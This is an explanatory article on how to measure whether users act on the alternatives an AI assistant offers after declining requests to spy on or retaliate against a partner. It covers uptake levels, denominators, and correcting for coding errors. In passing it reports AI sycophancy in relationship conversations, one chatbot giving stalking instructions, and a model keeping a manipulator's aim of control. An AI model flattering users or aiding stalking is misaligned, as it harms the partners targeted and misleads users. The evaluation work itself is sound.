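# Measuring whether users take up the alternative after an AI assistant declines a surveillance or retaliation request

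## What counts as taking up a redirection after a refusal?

People sometimes ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help that would hurt someone they know. In a surveillance request, the user wants help monitoring someone close to them without that person's knowledge or consent, for example by reading a wife's messages or tracking a boyfriend's location. In a retaliation request, the user wants help punishing, exposing, frightening or harassing someone they feel wronged by. Developers train assistants to decline many of these requests, and an assistant that declines often proposes a safer alternative, called a redirection. A redirection to a service outside the conversation, such as a helpline, is called a referral.

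Uptake means that the user acts on the redirection. A refusal removes one source of help but doesn't reduce the user's jealousy or anger, so the redirection is the part of the reply that might change what happens to the partner or ex. No published study appears to have measured uptake for surveillance or retaliation requests directly. Estimates have to be based on similar settings, and they vary considerably with how uptake is defined.

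### Two exchanges and five kinds of alternative

In the first of two invented examples, a husband writes that his wife has been texting late at night and now keeps her phone face down. He asks how to read her messages from his laptop. The assistant declines and offers to help him work out how to tell her what he has noticed and what he is afraid of.

In the second, a woman has found out that her ex-boyfriend cheated on her for a year. She asks for a neighbourhood group post containing his full name, his employer and screenshots of his private messages. The assistant declines and suggests that she write everything she wants to say in a letter and leave it unsent until the next evening. It also offers to explain how to report him if he has threatened her or kept her money.

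These replies already contain three kinds of redirection. Counselling and helplines are the other common ones, and uptake looks different for each.

| Redirection | Uptake inside the chat | Uptake outside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a conversation | The user gives details, asks for an opening sentence, revises the script | The user talks to the partner |
| A cooling-off draft | The user writes the angry letter with the assistant | The user lets the waiting time pass and sends or posts nothing harmful |
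| Legal or reporting routes | The user asks what evidence a court or a platform accepts, or drafts a complaint | The user files the complaint or sees a lawyer |
| Counselling | The user asks what sort of counsellor to look for, or what a first session involves | The user books a session and attends it |
| A helpline | The user asks whether calls are confidential, or opens the link | The user calls, texts or writes to the service |

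Uptake of the cooling-off draft is hard to measure because the draft succeeds when the user never posts, which leaves nothing to count. Uptake of the helpline is hard to measure because a caller may end up with a service that the assistant never named. Abuse professionals regard that as normal. In a study of customer support at security companies, a legal advocate argued that the choice of hotline hardly matters, because staff at any of them can refer a caller elsewhere. Counting only calls to the named number would miss people whom the referral helped.

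### Who asks, and what a good outcome would be

The closest look at people who want to watch a partner comes from infidelity forums. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) read a random sample of 750 threads from three of these forums and found 370 in which posters discussed using technology to look into a partner's private life. Most newcomers described a suspected or confirmed affair and asked what to do next, with questions such as "How do I move on?" Others wanted technical support, for instance to read a wife's Facebook messages, and many of them admitted they had already gone through a partner's texts or emails. Posters variously wanted to see a partner's past activity or have continuous access to the partner's phone. Many also wanted to identify the suspected lover by name, address or vehicle registration, which is close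 to retaliation. The sample covers only public, English-language infidelity forums, so it will overstate the share of jealous people among those who ask an assistant for this kind of help.

Some of these users are nonetheless jealous or hurt, and many of them would not fit the usual picture of an abuser. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) argues that partners also invade each other's privacy outside abusive relationships, and that onlookers tend to see an unfaithful partner as deserving it. In *The Role of Computer Security Customer Support in Helping Survivors*, Zou, McDonald and colleagues (2021) cite a 2020 survey by the security company NortonLifeLock in which 10% of respondents admitted using an app to monitor a current or former partner's messages, calls, emails or photos. The figure does not show why they did it. For the husband in the first example, though, the redirection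 fits the need fairly well, because he wants to know whether his marriage is in trouble and his wife can tell him. A good outcome is that he stays off her phone and either talks to her or decides that he cannot live with the doubt and leaves.

Help with a conversation is a poor redirection for someone who wants control over a partner, because a good script gives him a better way to get it. Tseng and colleagues list convincing a partner to give total access among the attacks that forum members recommend to one another, and that attack consists of talking. In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) built a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) with 55 requests from would-be manipulators and 55 from people on the receiving end. One of the manipulators' prompts complains that the other person is pulling away and asks how to "regain control of the conversation". With a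 general safety instruction in place, the small model they tested softened its tone but kept the goal of regaining control. Even the filter they had designed for relationship harm let through a reply that partly accepted that goal. The good outcome for such a user is that he stops trying to control his partner, but an uptake measure would record a success even if he used the script to extract a password.

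Worried relatives are another group, which the forum study does not cover because it looked only at partners. A father whose adult daughter has stopped answering his calls may ask how to see where her phone is. He is asking to monitor her without her consent, but he may also be right that she is in danger. It would be a bad result if he simply gave up after a refusal. Calling her friends or asking the police to check on her would address his concern without giving him ongoing access to her location.

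Some victims of abuse also ask questions that resemble an abuser's. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, collected survivors' questions from the research literature, Reddit and Quora. Their searches also turned up questions that looked like an abuser's, such as one asking for spyware that works properly on a recent iPhone. A woman who suspects that her husband has put spyware on her iPhone could type much the same question to find out whether it is possible. The researchers had only the wording to go on when they counted 139 of the 193 questions in their final sample as non-adversarial and flagged the other 54 for possible ill intent.

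The redirection offered to the husband could be dangerous for her, because talking openly about suspicions or suddenly changing passwords alerts an abuser that she has noticed. Prakash and colleagues had experts assess the answers of four chatbots, two of them built for abuse survivors. The most common safety failing was a missing warning against tipping off the abuser while collecting evidence (88 instances), followed by a missing warning that changes could lead to escalation (80). A user who followed such advice exactly would score high on uptake but might be worse off. She needs to contact an advocate at a time and from a device she judges safe.

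So the same act by the user can be a good result or a bad one, depending on who the user is. Tan and colleagues build this into their scoring of the assistant's side. For a reply *y* to a user in role *r*, their headline measure is

*g*<sub>r</sub>(*y*) = *H*(*y*) if the user is an attacker, and *P*(*y*) if the user is a victim,

where *H* records whether the reply helps with the harm and *P* whether it gives protective guidance. A measure of uptake would need a similar split, with a different target behaviour for each kind of requester.

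But *r* is rarely known. In the benchmark, the researchers wrote the prompts and knew which side each one came from. When they removed the labels, their filter separated the two sides fairly well, flagging 38 manipulators' prompts and one victim's prompt. Real users, however, leave things out, and some lie. Three of the five groups of abuse professionals interviewed by Zou and colleagues recommended checks for abusers posing as survivors. Errors also occur in the other direction. Ruth and Aimee, the two chatbots for survivors studied by Prakash and colleagues, answered two-thirds of the questions that looked like an abuser's.

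When customers of security companies report that someone is attacking their devices, the professionals whom Zou and colleagues interviewed advised referring them to help without verifying that they need it. A paralegal among them reasoned that a customer who is safe will look up the number, see that it belongs to a domestic violence helpline and ignore it, while one who needs it will follow up if she wants to. This reasoning is weaker for a user who has asked for help to spy. But if an assistant follows the advice, most people who see the helpline number will have no use for it, so a sensible policy will produce a low rate of calls. A developer who tried to raise the rate by showing the number only to obvious victims would miss the less obvious ones the policy is meant to reach.

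### Levels of uptake

"Acts on the redirection" can mean anything from a polite word to a changed life. Six levels cover most of the range:

1. The user acknowledges the alternative. The husband writes that maybe he should just talk to her.
2. The user works on it in the chat. He describes how their last argument went and asks for a calmer first sentence.
3. The user opens a referral, for example by clicking a link to a counselling service.
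4. The user contacts the service.
5. The user acts on the alternative in life. He has the conversation, or attends the session.
6. The other person comes to less harm. His wife's messages stay private, and nobody frightens or follows her.

Not every user passes through every level. Help with a conversation involves no service to contact, so the husband can go straight from the second level to the fifth. The woman with the cooling-off letter reaches the fifth level by waiting. The sixth level is the reason the others matter, but it differs in kind because it describes what happens to someone who never used the assistant and cannot be asked without revealing that the request took place.

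There is less evidence for the higher levels. The chat log can show the first two, though coders need rules for reading later turns, and a product's click records can show the third. The service knows about the fourth but usually not who referred the caller. Evidence for the fifth is mostly the user's own report. Delays also make uptake harder to measure. An administrative assistant in one of the focus groups run by Zou and colleagues advised giving survivors resources "to explore it on their own", since a direct transfer may be too much at that moment. A survivor given resources this way might call three weeks later from another phone, and a measure that stops counting after a day would record no uptake.

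Several published measures sound like uptake but don't meet even the first level. Prakash and colleagues surveyed 114 survivors on what they call actionability, meaning how confident respondents felt about acting on an answer and how difficult they expected it to be. These forecasts are useful for finding advice that nobody could follow, but they don't show whether anyone followed it. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the share of replies with protective guidance rose from 43% to 77% with their filter in place. The gain came from the manipulators' prompts, where the filter replaced a risky answer with a short refusal that points towards respectful communication, and these replies counted whether or not a manipulator read them.

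### Desistance, displacement and satisfaction

Three other outcomes of a refusal are easy to confuse with uptake. Desistance means the user stops pursuing the original aim, whether or not they take up the alternative. Displacement means they pursue it elsewhere, through another assistant, a search engine or a friend who knows about phones. Satisfaction is how they felt about the reply, which researchers usually measure by asking users to rate different styles of refusal.

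A user who reads the refusal, writes "thanks" and leaves has shown uptake at the first level at most. He may have thought the suggestion was good, or he may have been politely ending a useless exchange. The log doesn't show whether he then dropped the original request or turned to a search engine to pursue it. It would be a mistake to count him as a success because he wrote "thanks" or as a failure because he did no further work in the chat.

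Now suppose the husband accepts the help, revises the script twice, and has the talk with his wife that evening. He also installs a monitoring app on her phone, in case she lied. He has reached the fifth level of uptake, but he has not desisted, and because he got the app somewhere else, his case counts as displacement. He may be very satisfied with the assistant. If uptake were the only measure reported, his case would rank among the best outcomes in the data, even though his wife is under the surveillance that the refusal was meant to prevent.

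The reverse case, in which a user ignores the alternative but gives up his plan anyway, is at least as important. He might close the window, feel foolish the next morning and never try again. His partner is then as well off as she could be, even though uptake is zero. A bare refusal may produce a fair number of these cases simply by making the user wait, and an evaluation that measures only uptake will not count them in the refusal's favor.

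The woman with the unsent letter shows how taking up a redirection can lead to retaliation. She works on the letter for half an hour, which is solid uptake at the second level, and finishes with a well-organised account of everything her ex did, with dates. She may then delete it, as intended, or post it the next day with his name on top, in which case the redirection has supplied the draft for the retaliation. The two conversations would look the same up to the last line.

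It is hard to tell whether someone has given up spying, even when the whole discussion is public. Tseng and colleagues found a handful of threads in which forum members talked a poster out of spying. They told the poster that constant checking destroys the trust a relationship needs to recover, that it may defeat its own purpose, or that it could lead to a criminal record or damage a divorce case. These are roughly the reasons an assistant might give. A poster who agreed with them in the thread may still have gone on reading their partner's emails.

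The same forums illustrate what displacement can lead to. Many members said they had found their forum through a Google search about cheating. In about a third of the threads that touched on surveillance (32%, 38% and 35% on the three forums), other members encouraged the poster to continue or suggested something more invasive. One poster who had asked for emotional support was advised to go into "full snoop mode", with a voice recorder in the car and spyware on the computer. The data date from 2018 and 2019, and two of the three forums had gone quiet by then, so they are weak evidence of where a user would end up today. But they do show that someone whose request an assistant declines may find people who encourage him to go further than he intended, in which case the refusal has moved the harm elsewhere and perhaps increased it.

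A user who is refused can easily paste the same request into another assistant, which may comply because refusal rates differ between models. In the largest recent comparison, described at the end of this section, refusal rates on ten privacy-related prompts ranged from 60% for one model to 100% for four others. These rates are rough because each model was tested on only ten prompts. A developer sees only its own logs, so it can't distinguish a user who has switched to a more compliant product from one who has given up.

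### Out of how many?

The choice of denominator can change an uptake rate more than any improvement in wording. The usual denominator is the number of exposures, where an exposure is one occasion on which the assistant shows a user a refusal with a redirection.

Suppose 1,000 users each see one refusal that offers an alternative. 400 leave at once. Of the 600 who write something further, 180 work on the alternative in the chat. The uptake rate is 30% among those who stayed (180 of 600) and 18% among all who saw the offer (180 of 1,000). Both rates are correct, but the first covers only people who kept talking to an assistant that had just turned them down, who are presumably more open to suggestions than those who left.

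The choice of denominator matters more when a developer compares two versions of a refusal. Suppose a harsher version drives away 700 of 1,000 users, and 120 of the remaining 300 work on the alternative. Uptake rises from 30% to 40% among users who stayed, but falls from 18% to 12% among everyone who saw the redirection. The harsher version looks better on the first measure because it drove away reluctant users. Any comparison between versions must use everyone who saw the redirection as the denominator, since the refusal itself influences who stays.

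Using all exposures does not show what the 400 did. They count as non-uptake at the second level because they did no work in the chat, but that classification should not carry over to the fifth level. If a quarter of them had the conversation without further help, another 100 people took up the alternative in some form, and the total would be 280 in 1,000. A log cannot confirm or rule this out. The 18% is best reported as the share who worked on the alternative in the chat, without implying that the other 82% turned it down.

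Uptake can be counted per user or per exposure, where an exposure is one refusal with a redirection. The two rates can differ when a user restates a declined request in a later turn. If a user asks three times, gets a refusal with a redirection each time, and accepts the third offer, uptake is one in three by exposures and one in one by users. Counting exposures lowers the rate for an assistant that eventually persuades persistent users, while counting users hides how many attempts it took. The better unit depends on the question being studied, but a published rate that doesn't state its unit is close to useless.

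### How often there is anything to take up

Users can take up an alternative only if the refusal includes one, and often it does not. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 large language models on 200 harmful prompts, counting a model's standard and reasoning modes as two, and used another model to classify the 3,200 replies. The models declined in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 55% offered an alternative and 39% carried one out.

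In Li and colleagues' codebook, an offer proposes another topic or signals that the model is available for other tasks. A closing "Is there anything else I can help you with?" therefore counts, although nobody could meaningfully take it up. A carried-out alternative gives substantive help in the same reply, as when a model refuses to hack into an account and lists steps for securing one's own. Those steps would also count as an alternative to the husband's request, though they would do nothing about his marriage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the label records whether safer help is present, not how good it is.

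A single reply can both offer an alternative and carry one out, so the two published rates show only that the share of refusals with either kind is between 55%, if every carried-out alternative came with an offer, and 94%, if none did. The 39% rate for carried-out alternatives is the safer starting point for measuring uptake, though it leaves out specific and useful offers such as the one the husband got.

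Models vary widely around this average. GPT-4o offered an alternative in 4% of its refusals and carried one out in 7%. For GPT-5.3 the figures were 85% and 39%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro they were 13% and 67%. A user can copy an alternative the model has already written out and leave without replying, but must reply to get one the model has only offered. A developer that measured uptake by further work in the chat would therefore tend to find more of it when the model only offers, even if equal numbers of people used the help.

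Coders do not always agree on what an alternative is. On 77 refusals, the judging model matched human labels in 96% of cases for offers and 83% for carried-out alternatives. A third category, the normative suggestion, covers replies that recommend a better course of action than the one requested, such as having an honest conversation instead of manipulating someone. This may well be the most common form of redirection for surveillance and retaliation requests, but it was also among the hardest to code. When Li and colleagues tried a second model as judge, it identified only 6 of 20 suggestions that humans had marked and labelled the other 14 as offers, carried-out alternatives or both. If a study defines exposure by the presence of a redirection, this disagreement affects the denominator of its uptake rate.

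The uptake rate depends heavily on the denominator, as a rough calculation shows. If models decline 77% of harmful requests and carry out an alternative in 39% of those refusals, about 30 in 100 requests get a reply with substantive safer help. If 18% of the users who get such a reply work on the alternative, as in the invented example above, that is about 5 in every 100 users who asked. The same uptake is therefore 18% of exposures, about 7% of refusals, and about 5% of requests.

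The rates may not carry over to surveillance and retaliation requests. Only 10 of the 200 prompts fall under privacy, and the rest include weapons, elections and sexual content, where models behave differently. Each prompt was also a single message, while a real user may have spent an hour describing the affair before asking for the password. The newest models in the comparison came out in early 2026, and their successors may redirect more or less often. Li and colleagues measured only the models' replies, which no user saw, and they leave users' reactions, including attempts to negotiate, to later studies.

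## What can the rest of the conversation show?

Chat logs contain whatever users typed after a refusal, so they are the easiest evidence on uptake to obtain. To estimate an uptake rate from them, researchers have to find the refusals that offered an alternative, classify what users wrote next, check those classifications against human judgment, and state how uncertain the result is. Errors in finding the refusals or classifying the replies can easily be larger than the differences researchers want to measure.

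### Finding the exposures

The first step is to find the surveillance and retaliation requests that the assistant declined while suggesting an alternative. Keyword searches do this badly because victims and would-be spies use much the same words, so researchers tend to use a classifier, often a language model given a written definition of what to look for.

Even a very good classifier can produce mostly false positives when true cases are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is a true exposure, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of true exposures) and 99.9% specificity (it leaves 99.9% of other conversations unflagged). In a million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 true exposures and about 1,000 of the other 999,900 conversations. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations are therefore true exposures.

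An uptake rate calculated from the flagged set would mostly reflect the behavior of users who were flagged by mistake. If 15% of the true cases take up the alternative, but 40% of the false ones look like uptake because those users only wanted ordinary relationship advice, the rate in the flagged set is 38%.

Searching for refusals first reduces false positives, because every exposure includes a refusal and refusals are uncommon. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found them in about 2.5% of sampled responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, two public collections of real chats. If 1% of the million conversations contain a refusal, the 100 true exposures are among 10,000 conversations, and the same classifier would flag 90 true cases and about 10 false ones. That is optimistic, because a refused request to break into a stranger's account is easier to mistake for a surveillance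 request than a request for a recipe is. If specificity falls to 99% among refusals, slightly under half of the flagged conversations are true cases.

A refusal filter can also discard refusals that offer an alternative, which are the replies that matter most here. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two automatic judges to label refusals by 15 models in the same two collections. The judges agreed on 89% of first replies, but on one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations the second judge classed 82% of the refusals as compliance. Kireyev suspects that this model often refused softly, such as by declining one thing and supplying another in the same reply. Redirections take this form, so a strict filter would drop many of them and keep the blunt refusals, which offer no alternative.

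Finding what the classifier missed is harder still. In the example, it misses 10 true exposures in a million conversations, so someone reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation sample with the same known probabilities as the main sample and weighting the results to match. A researcher could then read many of the conversations with uncertain classifier scores and only a few of the rest, and still get an unbiased estimate for the whole log.

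### Coding what the user does next

Six codes cover most of what can follow a redirection. The examples continue the case of the husband who asked how to read his wife's messages.

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the alternative | The user supplies material for it or changes a draft | He describes their last argument and asks for a calmer opening |
| Asks about it | The user asks what it involves or whether it would help, without starting | He asks whether raising the subject would make things worse |
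| Restates the request | The user asks again for what the assistant declined | He asks again how to see her messages |
| Argues | The user disputes the refusal or the assistant's reading of the situation | He writes that a husband has a right to know |
| Changes subject | The user turns to something unrelated | He asks for help with a work email |
| Leaves | The user sends nothing further in this conversation | He closes the window |

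Only the first code meets the second level of uptake, where the user works on the alternative in the chat. A user who says only "thanks" and then stops replying belongs under "leaves", with a note that he acknowledged the offer.

A single turn often contains two acts. The husband may write that he will talk to his wife but wants to see the messages first. Published schemes tend to make coders choose one act per turn. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted users' replies into accepting, checking and challenging, and counted any mixed reply that included a challenge as challenging. That works for studying doubt, but here it would hide the combination of uptake and persistence that matters most to the wife, so coders should record both acts.

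Researchers should also code every later turn, because some users may accept only after several offers. The number of offers depends partly on the model. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) looked at conversations about suicidal thoughts in which the user kept declining outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 out of 10 refusals, while the four Claude models rarely recommended it. Measuring uptake per offer would therefore lower a persistent model's rate because it repeats the offer. The study coded the chatbots' replies and did not measure whether users took up the help. It also found that only 2% of replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it, so logs will seldom show why a user declined a referral.

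The "argues" code should be split to separate users who are correcting a misunderstanding from those who are pressing on with the declined request. Mental health users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) felt that the assistant had misunderstood them when it refused, and they wanted a chance to clarify what they meant. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age and was told to see a doctor. Someone who writes "it's my own phone" may likewise be correcting a misunderstanding, and coders should not count her with users who press on with a request to spy. Coders can't always tell the two apart, because a user can lie about whose phone it is.

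Users often restate requests even in chats without a refusal, so a count of restated requests should be compared with the rate in those chats. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) classified follow-up messages in writing sessions on Bing Copilot and WildChat. Restating was among the most frequent types, each of which appeared in 18–30% of sessions. Explicit praise, complaints and courtesies each appeared in only 1–5%. Few users will say they liked an alternative, so coders have to infer it from what users do with the alternative.

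Coders also need to code the assistant's later replies. If the assistant eventually provides what it first declined, the user may leave satisfied without saying anything more, and a coder who read only the user's messages could mistake that silence for desistance.

### What users did after refusals in public logs

Kireyev's study is the closest published analysis of what users do after a refusal, but it has no category for taking up an alternative. It covers conversations in which a model refused the user's opening request, limited to prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. The 13 groups with enough data, each covering one model in one set of chats, contained 22,242 refusals. Users sent another message after 3,046 of them (14%). A language model sorted these messages into categories, and the right-hand column below shows Kireyev's shares recalculated as percentages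 of all refusals.

| What the user did next | Share of the 2,651 messages containing text | Share of all 22,242 refused conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 58.3% | 6.9% |
| Escalated the pressure on the model | 19.5% | 2.3% |
| Changed topic | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Complained without asking again | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Said thanks or made small talk | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.2% |
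| Sent an empty message | – | 1.8% |
| Sent nothing | – | 86.3% |

More than three-quarters of the users who wrote something were still after what the model had declined. Many of these refusals probably offered no alternative, so this figure doesn't establish that almost nobody takes one up. Half of the refusals in the GPT-3.5-turbo group were no longer than 62 characters, about one short sentence. GPT-4o, which rarely offered an alternative in the comparison by Li and colleagues, accounts for two of the 13 groups. Users who did accept an alternative would probably appear under "changed topic", or under "repeated or rephrased" if they asked for a milder version of the same thing. The prompts also covered every sort of risky content, and Kireyev warns that people on these research platforms are disproportionately enthusiasts and testers.

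The share of users who sent nothing, 86%, is a poor measure of rejection because many users also leave after getting an answer. To isolate the effect of the refusal, Kireyev compared near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 groups of prompts, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. For the largest group, from GPT-4-Turbo, the estimates imply that 14% continued after a refusal and about 27% would have continued if the model had answered, so most of those who left would have left anyway.

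Biswas and Lin studied only users who replied. Among 368,644 exchanges in which the user responded to something checkable, 2,159 involved a refusal. Relative to accepting, users were 1.8 times as likely to check the reply after a refusal as after other replies, and 2.1 times as likely to challenge it. Leaving out users who said nothing makes refusals look more contentious than they would among all users who saw one. "Accepting" is also weak evidence that a user took up the alternative, since it includes anyone who moved on without visible doubt.

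### How coding errors distort the rate

Researchers usually have a language model do the coding, and its errors change the uptake rate in a predictable way. To measure those errors, people who haven't seen the model's codes label a sample of the same turns, which must include turns the model did not code as uptake. Biswas and Lin had one person review 200 replies that their classifier had marked as checking and 200 marked as challenging. The reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. These figures show how often a positive label was right, but not how many real cases the classifier missed. With only one reviewer, they also can't show whether two people would have agreed.

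Let *p* be the observed uptake rate and *θ* the true one. With sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, the observed rate combines correctly detected uptake with false alarms:

*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation for language models used as judges. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

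Suppose the coding model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. An observed uptake of 15% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 7%. In 1,000 exposures, about 71 users took up the alternative. The model correctly identified 57 of them but wrongly labeled 93 of the other 929 as uptake, so most of the 150 apparent cases are errors. An observed uptake of 30% needs almost no correction, since the true rate is about 29%. A developer who saw the observed rate rise from 15% to 30% after a wording change, and didn't correct for these errors, would report that uptake had doubled when it had quadrupled.

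The correction is unreliable when uptake is very low, which may well be the case here. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. With the same coding model, an observed 8% would become −3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes how the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%. If both were 60%, a one-point error in the observed rate would shift the corrected rate by five points.

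Some users may have taken up the alternative even when the observed rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge of transaction agents in live use that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. The judge reported no problems on one dataset, and the paper concludes that such a result can't even put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

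Comparing two styles of refusal carries a further risk, because the coding model may make different errors on each. Suppose 20% of users take up the alternative after either a warm or a blunt refusal, and the model detects 80% of those cases for each style. If it also miscodes politeness as uptake in 15% of the warm conversations without uptake, but in only 5% of the blunt ones, the measured rates will be 28% for warm refusals and 20% for blunt ones, a difference due entirely to coding errors.

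*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) deals with this by correcting each side of a comparison separately. In its example, the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. More human labels would have narrowed that range, but the correction would still have assumed that the 288 labelled items resembled the 300 in the comparison. Evaluators measuring redirections would therefore need to label turns from surveillance and retaliation conversations, including turns from each version under test.

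### Reporting the uncertainty

A rate should come with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the coding. Suppose that in the study with 1,000 exposures and an observed uptake of 15%, people labelled 200 turns, of which 50 were real uptake. Correcting for coding error lowers the estimate to 7%, with a 95% interval from about 0% to 14%. If the researchers ignore coding error, their interval is narrower, from about 13% to 17%, but it excludes the corrected estimate.

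Most of the interval's extra width comes from not knowing the specificity exactly, so more labels would help most on turns where the user does not take up the alternative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the labelling effort to shorten the interval.

Repeat users widen the interval further. In Kireyev's GPT-4-Turbo group, 93% of conversations came from an internet address with more than one conversation in the data. For the GPT-3.5-turbo group, the estimated effect of a refusal was an 8-point rise in the share of users who continued. Treating every conversation as independent gave an interval of 6 to 10 points. When Kireyev grouped conversations by user, the interval widened to −6 to +22 points, so the effect could no longer be distinguished from zero. People who ask repeatedly how to monitor a partner could widen the interval around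 an uptake rate in the same way.

One practical method is to resample the data thousands of times and recalculate the corrected rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for overlap between peer reviews. Each round redraws whole papers, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which were estimated from 164 labelled pairs. An uptake study would redraw whole users instead of papers.

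Better statistical methods cannot make up for too few cases. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were a true exposure, the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M would contain about 100. At the rate Kireyev found across all risky prompts, users would have sent another message in about 14 of them. Only developers have enough conversations to provide many more cases.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

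Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published one study from its own logs that comes close to the subject. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) used a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. Using a privacy-preserving analysis tool, researchers found that in about 38,000 of these, or 6%, users sought personal guidance, defined as asking what one should do in one's own life. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% (about 4,500) about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

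The main subject was sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Automated graders running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other domains. They were disputing guidance Claude had given, for example by criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, rather than objecting to refusals. The 21% therefore can't be used to estimate how often people argue after a declined surveillance request. The definition of guidance would also exclude many such requests. It covers a husband who asks whether he should confront his wife, but not one who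 wants instructions for reading her messages.

Claude's reaction to pushback does carry over. The graders found sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If a similar pattern holds after refusals, an assistant that first suggested an honest talk could drift into agreeing that the wife must be cheating, while the log would still show the user working on the script. Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to build training scenarios for its next models. When those models continued real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, since much else had changed between the models.

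In 22% of conversations, the user mentioned having sought other support, such as family, friends, professionals or digital sources. This figure doesn't measure uptake of referrals, because it includes people who had asked a friend before they opened Claude and leaves out anyone who got help but didn't mention it. Anthropic says transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom users would otherwise have asked, or how they acted on the guidance afterwards. It proposes following up through Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for interviewing users.

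The study's main text reports how often its graders recorded each behaviour, without correcting for their errors. Staff checked a small set of conversations by hand, all shared by users through the feedback button. People who send feedback may differ from those who don't, so the graders may not be as accurate on the full sample. The gap between 21% and 15% could shrink or grow if the graders recognise pushback more easily in arguments about partners than in questions about pensions.

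### Conversations that look better than they went

Working on the alternative at length would count as strong uptake, but a long conversation can also be a sign of trouble. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) was a two-week pilot in which college students submitted their ChatGPT conversations, each with a note on its purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The 194 usable conversations had an average rating of 4.19, but 45 of them (23%) had failed by the students' own account.

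Students reported failure in 30% of the conversations with follow-up messages and 12% of those without. Failed conversations averaged about 6 user messages, compared with 3 for successful ones. One student had 16 follow-up exchanges and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The researchers saw no sign of failure in the transcript, but the student noted that about 10% of what ChatGPT had provided was inaccurate, including citations and facts.

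The same thing could happen with a redirection. A husband who revises his opening sentence nine times may be preparing carefully, or he may have decided that no sentence will work. In the second case, he is more likely to go back to his original plan, even though he produces more of what a coder would count as uptake.

The pilot had just 25 students, who chose which conversations to report, were asked to leave out sensitive ones, and mostly wanted help with coursework and everyday tasks. Only one failure involved a refusal or a technical limit. We can therefore learn little from the failure rates about people who want to spy on a partner. The mismatch between transcripts and outcomes is more likely to apply to them, because a jealous user has more reason than a student to keep things out of the chat.

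### What happens outside the log

Once the user stops typing, the log doesn't show whether they gave up (desistance) or continued elsewhere (displacement). The easiest place to continue is a new chat with the same assistant. Kireyev notes that users often submitted near-identical prompts in separate conversations. A study that treats each conversation as a separate case would record the first conversation as a quiet exit, even though the user was still asking in another. A developer can detect this by linking conversations from the same account, with some loss of privacy, but not if the user logs out or uses a second account. Studies of warnings on Pornhub and Google Search have the same weakness when they measure desistance within a single session.

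A user who is refused may be able to get help from another assistant. For the Futurism article *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, Dupré gave five chatbots the same prompts about stalking. Grok answered in detail, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined, sometimes encouraging the user to seek mental health care. The test used a handful of prompts and one version of each product, so Grok may respond differently today. It shows that users could easily have switched assistants to get an answer at the time, but not how many would have done so.

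Search engines are an older route, and they led many members to the infidelity forums that Tseng and colleagues studied. Neither the forum study nor the press test followed anyone from a refusal to another source, so how often users make that move remains unknown.

Users sometimes say that they got help elsewhere, for example by writing that another chatbot was more helpful or that a friend has already set up the app. Coders should record such remarks, but they give only a minimum count of the users who did so. Kireyev found that in 9% of refused conversations the user visibly kept pursuing the request in the next message, and in 86% the user sent nothing more. The share of users who kept pursuing the request, in the conversation or elsewhere, could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all.

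## What do clicks on referral links show?
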